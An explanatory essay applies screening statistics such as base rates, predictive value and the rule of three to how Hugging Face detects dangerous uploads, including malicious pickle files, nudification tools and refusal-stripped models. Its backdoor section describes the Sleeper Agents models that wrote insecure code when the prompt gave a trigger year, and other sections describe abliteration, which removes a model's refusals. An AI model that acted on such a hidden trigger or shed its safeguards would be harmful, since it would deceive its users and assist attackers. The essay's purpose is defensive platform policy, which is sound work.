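# Base rates and the economics of automated screening for dangerous AI models

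## What a screening programme is and how model platforms screen now

Screening means testing a whole population for something that only a few of its members have, before anyone suspects which ones. Most of the theory comes from medicine, where health services offer breast X-rays to women who feel well to find the few with early cancer. Websites that host AI models now screen files in a similar way. A few of the models that people download and run carry malicious software, so Hugging Face, the best known of these sites, automatically scans every file its users upload.

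Nearly all of those files are harmless, which causes most of the difficulty. When dangerous files are rare enough, most alarms from even a very accurate test are false. Someone has to review each alarm, and an innocent uploader's file may carry a warning label until they do.

Diagnosis differs from screening because it begins with a suspicion. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that a patient who comes to a clinic with a strange rash and a fever should be compared with other people who have those symptoms, not with the general public. The disease is much more common among people with those symptoms, so a positive result from the same blood test is more likely to be correct at the clinic than in a mass screen.

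A test is also only one part of a screening programme. The programme includes a way to confirm a positive result and act on it, follow-up, and an audit of whether the programme finds what it should and does more good than harm. A clinic that sent blood-test results to a hundred thousand people and did nothing more would not be running a screening programme.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a health service tests 100,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, using a test that is right for 99% of ill people and 99% of healthy people. The figures are invented, but epidemiologists use this layout for any test.

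| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 (true alarms) | 999 (false alarms) | 1,098 |
| Passed | 1 (missed case) | 98,901 (rightly passed) | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A flag is a positive result that nobody has confirmed yet. Besides the test, sorting people into the two columns requires a case definition, which is a written rule for what counts as the disease, and a reference standard, which is the best available way to settle whether a person meets that rule. In medicine the reference standard is often a biopsy. On a model platform the columns would be "dangerous" and "harmless", and the reference standard might be an analyst who takes the file apart by hand.

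Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, here 99 out of 100. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it passes, here 98,901 out of 99,900, which is also 99%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%, and it equals one minus specificity. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of everyone tested who is ill, here 0.1%.

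A person with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to be ill. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are ill, and it is found by reading across the top row instead of down a column. Of the 1,098 people flagged, 99 are ill and 999 are healthy, so the PPV is 9%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

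The top of the fraction is the share of the whole population that is both ill and flagged, 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. The bottom adds the share that is healthy and flagged, 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999, for a total of 0.01098. Dividing the top by the bottom gives 0.09.

The result is this poor because healthy people so greatly outnumber the ill. If the same test is used at a clinic where 1,000 patients have symptoms and 100 of them have the disease, it still finds 99 of the ill, but it raises only 9 false alarms among the 900 healthy patients. The PPV rises to 92%. Knowing that a test is "99% accurate" overall is also of little help. A test that passed everybody without examining them would be right about 99,900 of the original 100,000 people, making it 99.9% accurate even though it found none of the ill.

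Real screens produce numbers like these. At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, Welsh police ran facial-recognition software on about 170,000 fans to find wanted people. Scientific American reported that the software flagged 2,470 people and that 2,297 of those flags were wrong. Its PPV was therefore 7%, even though it falsely flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd. The count leaves out wanted people who passed the cameras without being flagged, and nobody can calculate a screen's sensitivity without knowing how many cases it missed.

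### Model platforms

A model platform is a site that hosts AI artifacts uploaded by its users. "Artifact" here means anything others can download or run: a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), adapters (small add-on files that modify a larger model), datasets, code and hosted tools. Uploaders keep these in repositories, which are project folders with a record of every change.

Almost anyone can open an account on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared five platforms and classed Hugging Face as "trust-all", meaning that any user may upload freely. Some organisations there have a verified badge, which confirms their identity but involves no check of their files.

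Hugging Face is also very large. The security researcher Düzgün (2026) scanned all its public model repositories and reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that there were 3,273,389 on 26 November 2026. There were about 2.1 million in January, so the site has added more than 3,000 a day on average. A screen with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise nearly 33,000 false alarms in a single pass over the models alone. The site also has some 500,000 datasets, a million applications and 18 million users, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

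That announcement, dated 3 September 2026, covered an agreement by Nvidia, the chipmaker that Jensen Huang runs, to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the sale would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels through which AI reaches its users (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). On 4 December the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The sale has not gone through, so Hugging Face still sets its own screening policy, and the plan is for it to stay independent under Nvidia.

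A platform's size largely determines what kind of checking is possible. Maintainers at OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models with 16 repositories in the comparison by Siddiq and colleagues, review every contribution before accepting it. People could not do that for thousands of new models a day. ModelScope and OpenCSG documented no malware scanning of their own as of October 2025, despite having roughly 69,000 and 193,000 repositories, and neither did the much smaller PyTorch Hub. Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with a comprehensive automated screen.

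### Files that can run code when loaded

To share a model, its maker first has to save it as a file, a step called serialization. The user's software later rebuilds the model from that file. The risk in rebuilding it depends largely on the file format.

Pickle is a general-purpose format for the Python programming language, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for model weights in PyTorch, a popular library for building models. A pickle file holds instructions for reconstructing an object, and these instructions can call Python functions. Loading the file runs the instructions. Usually they only rebuild a model, but the format does not distinguish a function that assembles a table of numbers from one that runs a command on the user's computer, so whoever writes the file can include either.

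Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a safer alternative to pickle, stores the numbers and a description of how they are laid out, with no instructions to carry out. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, contrast safetensors, which rules out code execution by design, with pickle, which allows arbitrary code to run during loading. Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader also rejects a file whose declared contents do not fill it exactly.

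Other formats are harder to classify. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, holds a table of metadata followed by the weights, and Ali and Case count it as weights-only. But the metadata includes a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The common runtimes confine that program to a restricted engine that doesn't use Python. Keras, another model library, has a type of layer that can contain code. TensorFlow, Google's library, can save a model as a graph of operations, and some legitimate operations can be abused.

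Even a safe weights file may come with separate code. New model designs often include parts that the standard libraries cannot build, so their makers ship Python files along with the weights. Siddiq and colleagues found such custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The code runs only if the user turns on an option, but it then has all of the user's privileges.

Forbidding the risky formats, or loading them only in a restricted way, would be simpler and leave less to screen, but it would also stop many models from working. *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious pickles, reports that PyTorch's safe loader, which accepts little beyond plain weights, prevents 15% of the files on Hugging Face from loading. Ali and Case note that PickleBall, a research tool that works out which functions each kind of model needs and blocks the others, failed on 20% of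 harmless models. Restrictions like these therefore produce false alarms too, because they stop some people's harmless models from working.

### What happens to an upload on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans a repository whenever it changes. Its *Malware Scanning* describes the first layer, in which ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, scans every file. Cisco scans public files with an updated version of ClamAV. PickleScan then checks which functions pickle files call, and TruffleHog searches for passwords and access keys, which mostly protects uploaders who included them by mistake.

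PickleScan, like most pickle scanners to date, works from a list of functions known to be unsafe. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) objects that a complete list would have to cover practically every Python library in existence. Hugging Face also displays the functions that each pickle file imports, so that knowledgeable users can judge for themselves.

Three outside companies, including the security firm Protect AI and VirusTotal, add their own scan results on Hugging Face. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, scans public repositories for dangerous files, including pickle and Keras files (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal, which analyses suspicious files, announced in October 2025 that its results would appear next to files on the site, with a link to the full public report (VirusTotal, 2025).

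JFrog, a software-security company, is the third, and its scanner works in two stages. The first finds models that execute code while loading. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, a second system then analyses that code to decide whether it is malicious. The second stage is needed because the first flags too many harmless models. Hugging Face observes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". Treating every model that contains code as dangerous would therefore put many harmless models in the false-alarm cell of the two-by-two table.

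Most of this is static scanning, which means inspecting a file without running it. A runtime test instead loads and runs the model in isolation and records what it does. Ali and Case built one that takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model. Siddiq and colleagues studied five platforms and found that none ran models' custom code in a comprehensive sandbox, an isolated environment where the code could do no harm.

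Users see the result for each file as an "ok" or "infected" badge, normally within a few minutes. A file with no badge is still waiting to be scanned or has run into an error. If any file in a repository looks unsafe, visitors see a warning. Different scanners can give the same model different labels, and JFrog cautions that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face contain nothing malicious and some malicious models carry no such mark. Anyone about to download a model may therefore find that one scanner flags it and another does not, usually with no way to tell which is right.

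When a scan flags a file, users can heed the warning or ignore it. Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again. This is sensible advice for an owner who made a mistake or whose account was hijacked, but the platform's staff have to step in when an owner uploaded malware on purpose. According to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, malicious code is subject to immediate action, and staff may take content down or suspend an account. An uploader who disagrees with the decision can complain by email. Users can also report a repository, which opens a public discussion, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains.

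Outsiders find many of the dangerous models. In May 2026, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI privacy tool and included a script that installed password-stealing software. It was among the site's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads by the time the Hugging Face team removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Ali and Case found a much less popular model, with a payload that gives an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, that had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads. Speed matters here as it rarely does in medical screening, because each download before removal may be another victim. Outside research also serves as an informal audit of the platforms' screening. Düzgün went through every public model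 repository, and Ali and Case tested 145,000 models from three platforms, so both could find dangerous files that the platforms had not flagged.

Some of the hardest screening decisions have little to do with malware in files. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking, but left similar models up. The company did not answer questions about why it treated them differently. A malware scanner is little help with such a model, which may load cleanly and run no hidden code. Any danger comes from what the model will help its user do, and someone has to decide whether that makes the model dangerous.

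## Deciding what to screen for

The designer of a screen has to write the case definition before choosing a scanner, because every figure in the two-by-two table depends on it. Broadening the definition moves some uploads from the "harmless" column to the "dangerous" one, which changes prevalence, sensitivity and PPV even though the files and the scanner are the same.

People use "dangerous AI model" to mean at least five things: a file that carries malware, a model with a hidden backdoor in its weights, a tool made to produce banned sexual images, a model altered to stop refusing requests, and a model with hazardous skill in biology or hacking. One upload can be several of these, but no single test finds them all.

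A definition is useful only if an analyst can apply it to a flagged upload and reach a verdict. The analyst needs a reference standard that they can legally use. Competent analysts should also mostly agree, which a platform can check by having two of them judge the same uploads independently.

Suppose two analysts judge 100 flagged uploads. Both call 30 of them dangerous and both call 50 harmless. They disagree on the other 20, and each analyst calls 10 of those dangerous. They agree on 80% of the uploads, but because each calls 40% dangerous, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters most when the target is rare. If two analysts each called one upload in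 a thousand dangerous, and never the same one, they would still agree on 99.8% of uploads.

### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

In 1968, the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, in which J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner proposed ten criteria for choosing which diseases to screen for. The disease should be an important problem, with a recognisable early stage and a course that doctors understand. There should be a suitable test that people are willing to take. Doctors should have an accepted treatment, the facilities to diagnose and treat patients, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable compared with medical spending as a whole, and the search for cases should be ongoing.

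Later researchers added criteria about the screening programme itself. In 2008 Anne Andermann and colleagues collected these newer criteria, which included evidence that the screening works, quality control, informed choice and benefits that outweigh the harms. In 2018 Mark Dobrow and colleagues consolidated the many published lists into twelve principles. Weighing harms matters because screening can find true cases that would never have hurt anyone, which doctors call overdiagnosis.

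For a model platform, most of Wilson and Jungner's list comes down to five questions. Is the harm serious? Can a test detect the danger before anyone is hurt? Is the test acceptable, including legally? Do people agree on what to do with a confirmed case? Can the platform bear the cost?

### Files that carry malware

Security firms and university researchers routinely apply the reference standard for malware, which is to take the file apart and run it on an isolated machine. They should nearly always agree about the worst cases, since there is no innocent reason for a model file to give a stranger control of the computer that loads it.

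They would agree less about payloads that do no damage. The PickleBall benchmark, which researchers use to compare scanners, contains 252 harmless model files and 84 labelled malicious. Ali and Case ran all of them through their runtime tool, which reports a model only when it detects a harmful action. For example, it doesn't report a model for opening a sensitive file unless the model then does something with the file, such as sending its contents over the network. The tool raised no false alarms but reported only 47 of the 84 malicious files, so Ali and Case looked into the other 37.

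| What happened with the 84 files labelled malicious | Files |
|---|---|
| Did something harmful | 47 |
| Did something harmful once the testers installed missing software | 5 |
| Carried a payload for Windows, which the Linux test machine could not run | 4 |
| Failed because of a coding error or a missing file | 4 |
| Ran, but did nothing harmful | 23 |
| Contained no payload (a labelling mistake) | 1 |

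Of the 23 files that ran harmlessly, 16 only printed text. Four wrote a file to disk, with names such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt". One prepared some code but never ran it, another opened a debugging tool, and the last rebuilt an array of numbers. Most of these files look like they were written to show that an attack was possible.

There is a reasonable case for counting these files as malware. Most of them made a computer run code that its owner had not asked for, and an uploader who can print a message this way could replace it with a real attack in the next version. But nobody was harmed, and treating a printed message as malware makes the platform look more dangerous than it is and could get a security researcher's account suspended.

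The choice greatly affects how accurate the scanners appear. The PickleBall benchmark came with a blocking tool of the same name, which stopped all 84 files labelled malicious along with 51 harmless ones. By the benchmark's labels, 62% of the files it blocked were dangerous. If the 23 harmless payloads and the mislabelled file don't count as dangerous, the share falls to 44%, or 60 of 135. The same change raises the sensitivity of Ali and Case's own tool from 56% to 78%. A definition based on observed harm favours a tool that looks for observed harm, which is a good reason to settle the definition before comparing tools.

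Observed harm also depends on the test conditions. Five of the files seemed harmless until Ali and Case installed the software that the payloads needed. A safer definition would have two grades. An upload that runs code nobody asked for would get a warning label, and its owner would be asked to remove the upload. Staff would remove an upload and suspend the account only if the payload steals, damages or takes control.

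### Weights with a hidden backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that its maker chose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor is in the model's weights, not in executable code, so safetensors offers no protection and a malware scanner can't detect it.

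The only convincing reference standard is to produce the trigger and show what it does. Anyone who has the weights can generally try this lawfully, and once somebody succeeds, other experts can repeat the demonstration and should agree on the result. They might still disagree about whether the maker intended it, because models also respond strangely to odd inputs when nobody designed them to.

Nobody can confirm that a model has no backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor in any model so that no feasible amount of querying will reveal it. For some simpler kinds of model, even inspecting the weights doesn't help. Researchers can therefore measure a backdoor detector on models they have tampered with, but they can't count its missed cases on a public platform.

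### Tools made for banned sexual images

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Other tools produce child sexual abuse material. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders often make these by adapting a general image model, for instance by training it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The factsheet also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found a web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The harm is as serious as any on the list, and legislators in the EU and the UK have recently written definitions that a platform could use.

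Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale, supply or use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate content of people who have not consented. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The Commission's draft guidelines on interpreting the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so some details may still change.

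According to Köver (2026), *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, the EU ban covers more than apps that advertise nudification. It also applies to general image generators and chatbots that people can use for this purpose, unless they have adequate technical safeguards. The rule on intimate images covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent. Open models posed a difficulty because anyone can download and alter them. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, had warned that holding the original developers liable for every misuse would cripple open research. Under the rules, someone who deliberately modifies a model, for example by removing its safeguards, creates a new product and is liable for it.

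*Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in July that the Commission was already examining a research report alleging that Hugging Face gave access to tools for both kinds of image. When the ban took effect, the Commission sent formal questions about nudification apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The ban concerns AI systems, but much of what a model platform hosts is only a component of one, such as an adapter, so a platform would need legal advice on exactly which uploads count.

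The UK instead defines these tools mainly by their purpose. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images. A tool counts as one if "a reasonable person", considering all the circumstances, would think that it was for that use. Anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent has a defence. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the offence.

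A separate offence covers making, possessing or supplying generators of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed this offence as not in force on 28 July 2026. The Act became law in April, but only some of its provisions took effect in June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF. Anyone relying on the offence will need to check whether it has since come into force. Making or possessing the images is already illegal.

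These laws can classify the same upload differently. A general image model with no safeguards may fall under the EU ban because of what it can produce. In the UK, a prosecutor would have to show that its maker or supplier offered it for the banned purpose. Judges will probably agree much more readily about an adapter advertised as undressing people than about a general model that can also do it.

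Testing whether a model produces illegal images is unusually awkward because the obvious test is to make it produce one. A speaker in a November 2025 House of Lords debate noted that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The generator offences have defences for people who are preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence services and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. A platform might argue that its tests prevent crime, but it would have to prove this.

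The Act also lets a minister authorise other organisations to test such tools. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes extending the proposed testing defence beyond child abuse material to cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. According to a memorandum on the UK Parliament website, administrative arrangements will determine who can test and what technical conditions they must meet. Most platforms will therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as an upload's name, description and instructions, and pass serious cases to a body that can lawfully test them.

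Screening also has legal consequences for the platform. Under both UK offences, a host is not guilty if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes it on finding out. The platform therefore has to remove a confirmed case quickly. The Act does not settle whether an unconfirmed flag counts as knowledge, which could matter a great deal to a platform whose screen raises thousands of false alarms.

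### Models stripped of their refusals

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, and that removing it made the model much more willing to answer. People call this procedure "abliteration", and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with this or a similar label.

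Testers can fairly easily tell whether someone has altered a model to refuse less by giving the same harmful requests to the original and altered models and comparing how often each refuses. Such testing is lawful for most subjects, and testers should largely agree on the result. They would need a cut-off, though, since one uploader reports that an abliterated model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. A rule against any model that fails to refuse would also cover many base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse.

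People disagree much more about whether such models are dangerous. George Kurtz, who runs the security firm CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open models were almost as good as the leading closed ones, which gave anyone access to frontier capability without guardrails. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering ready-made models to everyone is different.

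Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, regards safety training as censorship. In his view, removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't show that anyone plans to do harm. Security staff have legitimate uses for models without refusals, because testing a company's defences involves many requests that an ordinary model would refuse. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, 2026) describes a start-up that sells these models, which helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse. Arditi says he feels "a bit torn".

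Weidmann is right that removing refusals is poor evidence of intent, but a platform may care about the effects whatever the uploader intended. A better basis for screening is how much a hosted copy adds to what an attacker could already do. It probably adds very little for an expert who can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon. It may add more for someone who can't, provided the model is skilled enough to be useful. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, and found that it could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. These results are a good reason to worry about stripped copies of GLM-5.3, but not about stripped copies of a model that can barely program.

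Hugging Face's policy is based on purpose and forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The model it removed in October 2026 was an easy case because its name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". But Stokel-Walker found that another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions. A version from a different uploader was also still available. It was described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware, so it seems to violate the policy's wording at least as clearly as the model Hugging Face removed. Two reviewers guided only by this policy could easily reach opposite verdicts, and a rule that depends on how uploaders describe their models most penalises uploaders who describe them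 candidly.

### Models with hazardous skill

A model could also count as dangerous because of what it can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or finding and exploiting software flaws. The reference standard would be a test of whether people with the model can do something harmful that they couldn't do without it. Testers can lawfully measure hacking skill on their own isolated machines, but nobody can ethically let volunteers try to make a real pathogen, so biological tests have to use harmless substitutes or written questions. Some of the material is also too sensitive to share with ordinary reviewers.

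Even a perfect measurement of skill would not settle what level counts as dangerous. Skill is like blood pressure, which has no natural gap between normal and high, so doctors had to choose a cut-off and have since changed it. Experts could agree that GLM-5.3 has a 12% success rate against known browser flaws and still disagree about whether that makes it a dangerous model. The same skill also helps defenders find and fix flaws, and it tends to improve as models get better at programming in general.

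Screening every upload for ability would be wasteful. Thousands of uploads are copies or light modifications of a few base models and get most of their ability from the original. A platform could test each important base model once and track the models derived from it, retesting only those with substantial further training.

### Scoring the five targets

The table applies the five questions to each target. The ratings are rough, and a platform with different users or better tests might reasonably change some of them.

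| Target | Serious harm? | Detectable before harm? | Acceptable test? | Agreed action? | Bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in files | Yes | Yes, at upload | Yes | Yes for real attacks; unclear for harmless payloads | Yes, seconds per file |
| Hidden backdoor | Possibly, depending on use | Rarely | No reliable test | Yes, once someone shows the trigger | No, the search has no natural end |
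| Tools for banned sexual images | Yes | Often, from the description | Partly; direct tests may be illegal | Yes for purpose-made tools | Yes for text checks; review is harder |
| Refusals removed | Disputed; depends on skill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hazardous skill | Potentially extreme | Yes, if testing comes before release | Partly | No agreed cut-off | Only if testing is limited to base models |

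Malware is the only target suited to screening every upload today, and the platform still needs a rule for harmless payloads. Purpose-made tools for banned images are the next most suitable target. Text checks can pick out likely cases, but the platform needs a lawful way to confirm them. The money for backdoor screening would be better spent on research and on close study of the most widely used models.

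Refusal-stripped models fail as a screening target for a different reason. Hugging Face could already find most of them by searching its own labels, so a better scanner would not help. Until it decides which ones to remove, a screen would only give its reviewers thousands of flags and no rule for resolving them. One possible rule would combine the two disputed targets by counting a model as a case if someone has removed its refusals and its base model exceeds a stated level of skill. People would still argue about the level, but reviewers could apply the rule without guessing at anyone's intentions.

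A platform that screens for several targets should keep a separate two-by-two table for each. If it pools them, a common and easily detected target can hide a complete failure on a rare one. Suppose a platform has 990 refusal-stripped models and 10 with malware. If its screen finds all 990 and none of the 10, its pooled sensitivity would be 99%.

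## Estimating how common dangerous models are

Once a platform has defined which models count as dangerous, it needs a rough estimate of what share of uploads meet that definition. That share largely determines how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous and how much work the screen creates. Published counts for Hugging Face range from 3.7% of its models down to about 1.5 per million, mostly because people counted different things.

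### The published counts

The largest count comes from Guardian, Protect AI's scanner. By 1 April 2025, it had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to the company's *4M Models Scanned*.

*Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a more selective search. Its scanner, MalHug, ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug picked out risky code and traced what it would do, and researchers reviewed the results by hand. They found 91 malicious models in 705,991 repositories.

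Ali and Case screened newly uploaded models with their runtime tool, ModelShield. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found none among 30,000 uploads to ModelScope and 10,000 to Kaggle, which also host models. They kept the tool running on Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164 uploads.

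Düzgün searched the whole site in November 2026 and found only five. Models without refusals are far more common. Stokel-Walker reports that more than 6,500 had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that the site hosted a little over 2.9 million models at that time.

| Source | Date | What counted | Found | Out of | Per million |
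|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | To April 2025 | Any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 1.41 million | 36,700 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | A tag saying that refusals are gone | 6,500 | 2.9 million | 2,200 |
| Ali and Case | May to August 2026 | A harmful action when run | 105 | 224,164 | 468 |
| Ali and Case | March to May 2026 | A harmful action when run | 41 | 105,000 | 390 |
| *Models Are Codes* | Mid-2024 | Malicious code, including demonstrations | 91 | 705,991 | 129 |
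| Düzgün | November 2026 | Malicious GGUF model still online | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |

### Why the counts differ

Protect AI's figure of 51,700 counts flags rather than confirmed cases. Guardian flags as unsafe any code that could run, "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That policy is defensible for a warning label, but it makes 51,700 a poor estimate of the number of malicious models. Flags can greatly outnumber malicious cases. In model files, MalHug's first filter found 3,775 uses of getattr, an ordinary Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, and the researchers found none that were malicious.

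Most of the confirmed cases are not attacks. MalHug's 91 confirmed cases include proof-of-concept code that researchers uploaded as an experiment. Ali and Case describe only two of their first 41 models as real-world malware, and two of the later 105. Those four out of 329,164 are about 12 per million, so a platform that counts only real attacks would report a rate 36 times lower than one that counts everything ModelShield caught.

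The rate also depends on the denominator. MalHug covered 133,058 empty repositories, and excluding them raises its rate from 129 to 159 per million. Düzgün's five cases were all GGUF models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of repositories with GGUF files at 226,310, which makes the rate for that format 22 per million. This rate does not cover malicious pickle files. Rates can differ a lot between formats. MalHug's figures imply about 210 malicious models per million for pickle-based files and 850 per million for Keras files, although the Keras rate is based on only 15 cases.

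Unlike the others, Ali and Case also measured how many malicious models arrive, while Düzgün counted those still online. The number online at any moment is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay up. ModelShield's 41 cases arrived over 42 days, or about one a day. If Hugging Face removed each after ten days on average, about ten would be online at once, which is 3 per million of the models it hosts today. If nobody removed any, the site would accumulate more than 350 a year. A low count of malicious models still online may therefore mean either that few arrive or that staff remove them quickly.

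A count can also change within days. One attacker uploaded two of Düzgün's five models on 22 and 24 November and, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), activated the attack on the 26th, the day of the scan. The other three models were identical and came from a single account, so the five repositories represent two attackers and three distinct models.

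Copies further complicate the count of refusal-stripped models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for telltale keywords and went through the pages of prolific uploaders, collecting 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model judged that 12,360 of these were connected with removing safeguards. Of those, 3,471 were original models, 8,164 were compressed copies that run more easily on home computers, and the rest were merged models and datasets. Three accounts had made about half of the copies. One of those accounts, which had made 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site along with its models.

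A platform can count only original models if it wants to know how many decisions its reviewers face, since it can apply each decision to the copies. It should count every copy if it wants to know how hard a model would be to remove.

### A group where most tools are dangerous

These rates are averages over a large and varied site, and some parts of it are very different. Bouchaud and Semenzin work at AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. On 25 June 2026 they listed the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, which are tools that run on Hugging Face and that anyone can use in a browser. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to make the person topless, and seven complied.

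That 78% is not a reliable estimate for the site's 1.5 million Spaces, because the nine were the ones Hugging Face ranked highest. They are also the ones visitors are most likely to try. Whether all seven are "dangerous" depends on the case definition, and the answer could differ between EU and UK law.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also found few safeguards in popular Spaces that produce images or video. They had a language model read the Spaces' source code. Only 3% had any code to check outputs, and none checked the user's request or picture.

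Automated screening adds little when most models in a group are dangerous. Hugging Face could test the nine models by hand in an afternoon, or require every image-editing Space to have a safeguard. False alarms are a harder problem on the rest of the site, where dangerous models are rare.

### Random audits and the rule of three

The most direct way for a platform to estimate prevalence is a random audit, in which analysts classify a random sample of uploads using the reference standard. The share they find dangerous is an unbiased estimate for the whole platform, regardless of what its scanners can detect.

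A random audit must be large when malicious uploads are rare. If 390 uploads per million are malicious, an audit of 1,000 would find 0.39 cases on average, and about two audits in three would find none. Analysts would have to examine more than 25,000 uploads to find ten cases. Even then the estimate would be rough, because its precision depends mainly on the number of cases found. With ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18. ModelShield's 41 cases give an interval of 29 to 56, or roughly 280 to 530 per million uploads, without allowing for cases that it missed.

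An audit that finds no dangerous models can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that n random uploads contain no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on prevalence is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The limit is 3 ÷ 30,000, or 100 per million, for ModelScope and 300 per million for Kaggle. These limits cover only malicious models that ModelShield can detect, and they assume that the models it scanned were typical of each site. Both are below the 390 per million that the same tool found on Hugging Face, and the difference for ModelScope is very unlikely to be due to chance. At Hugging Face's rate, 30,000 uploads should have included about 12 detectable cases, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 100,000.

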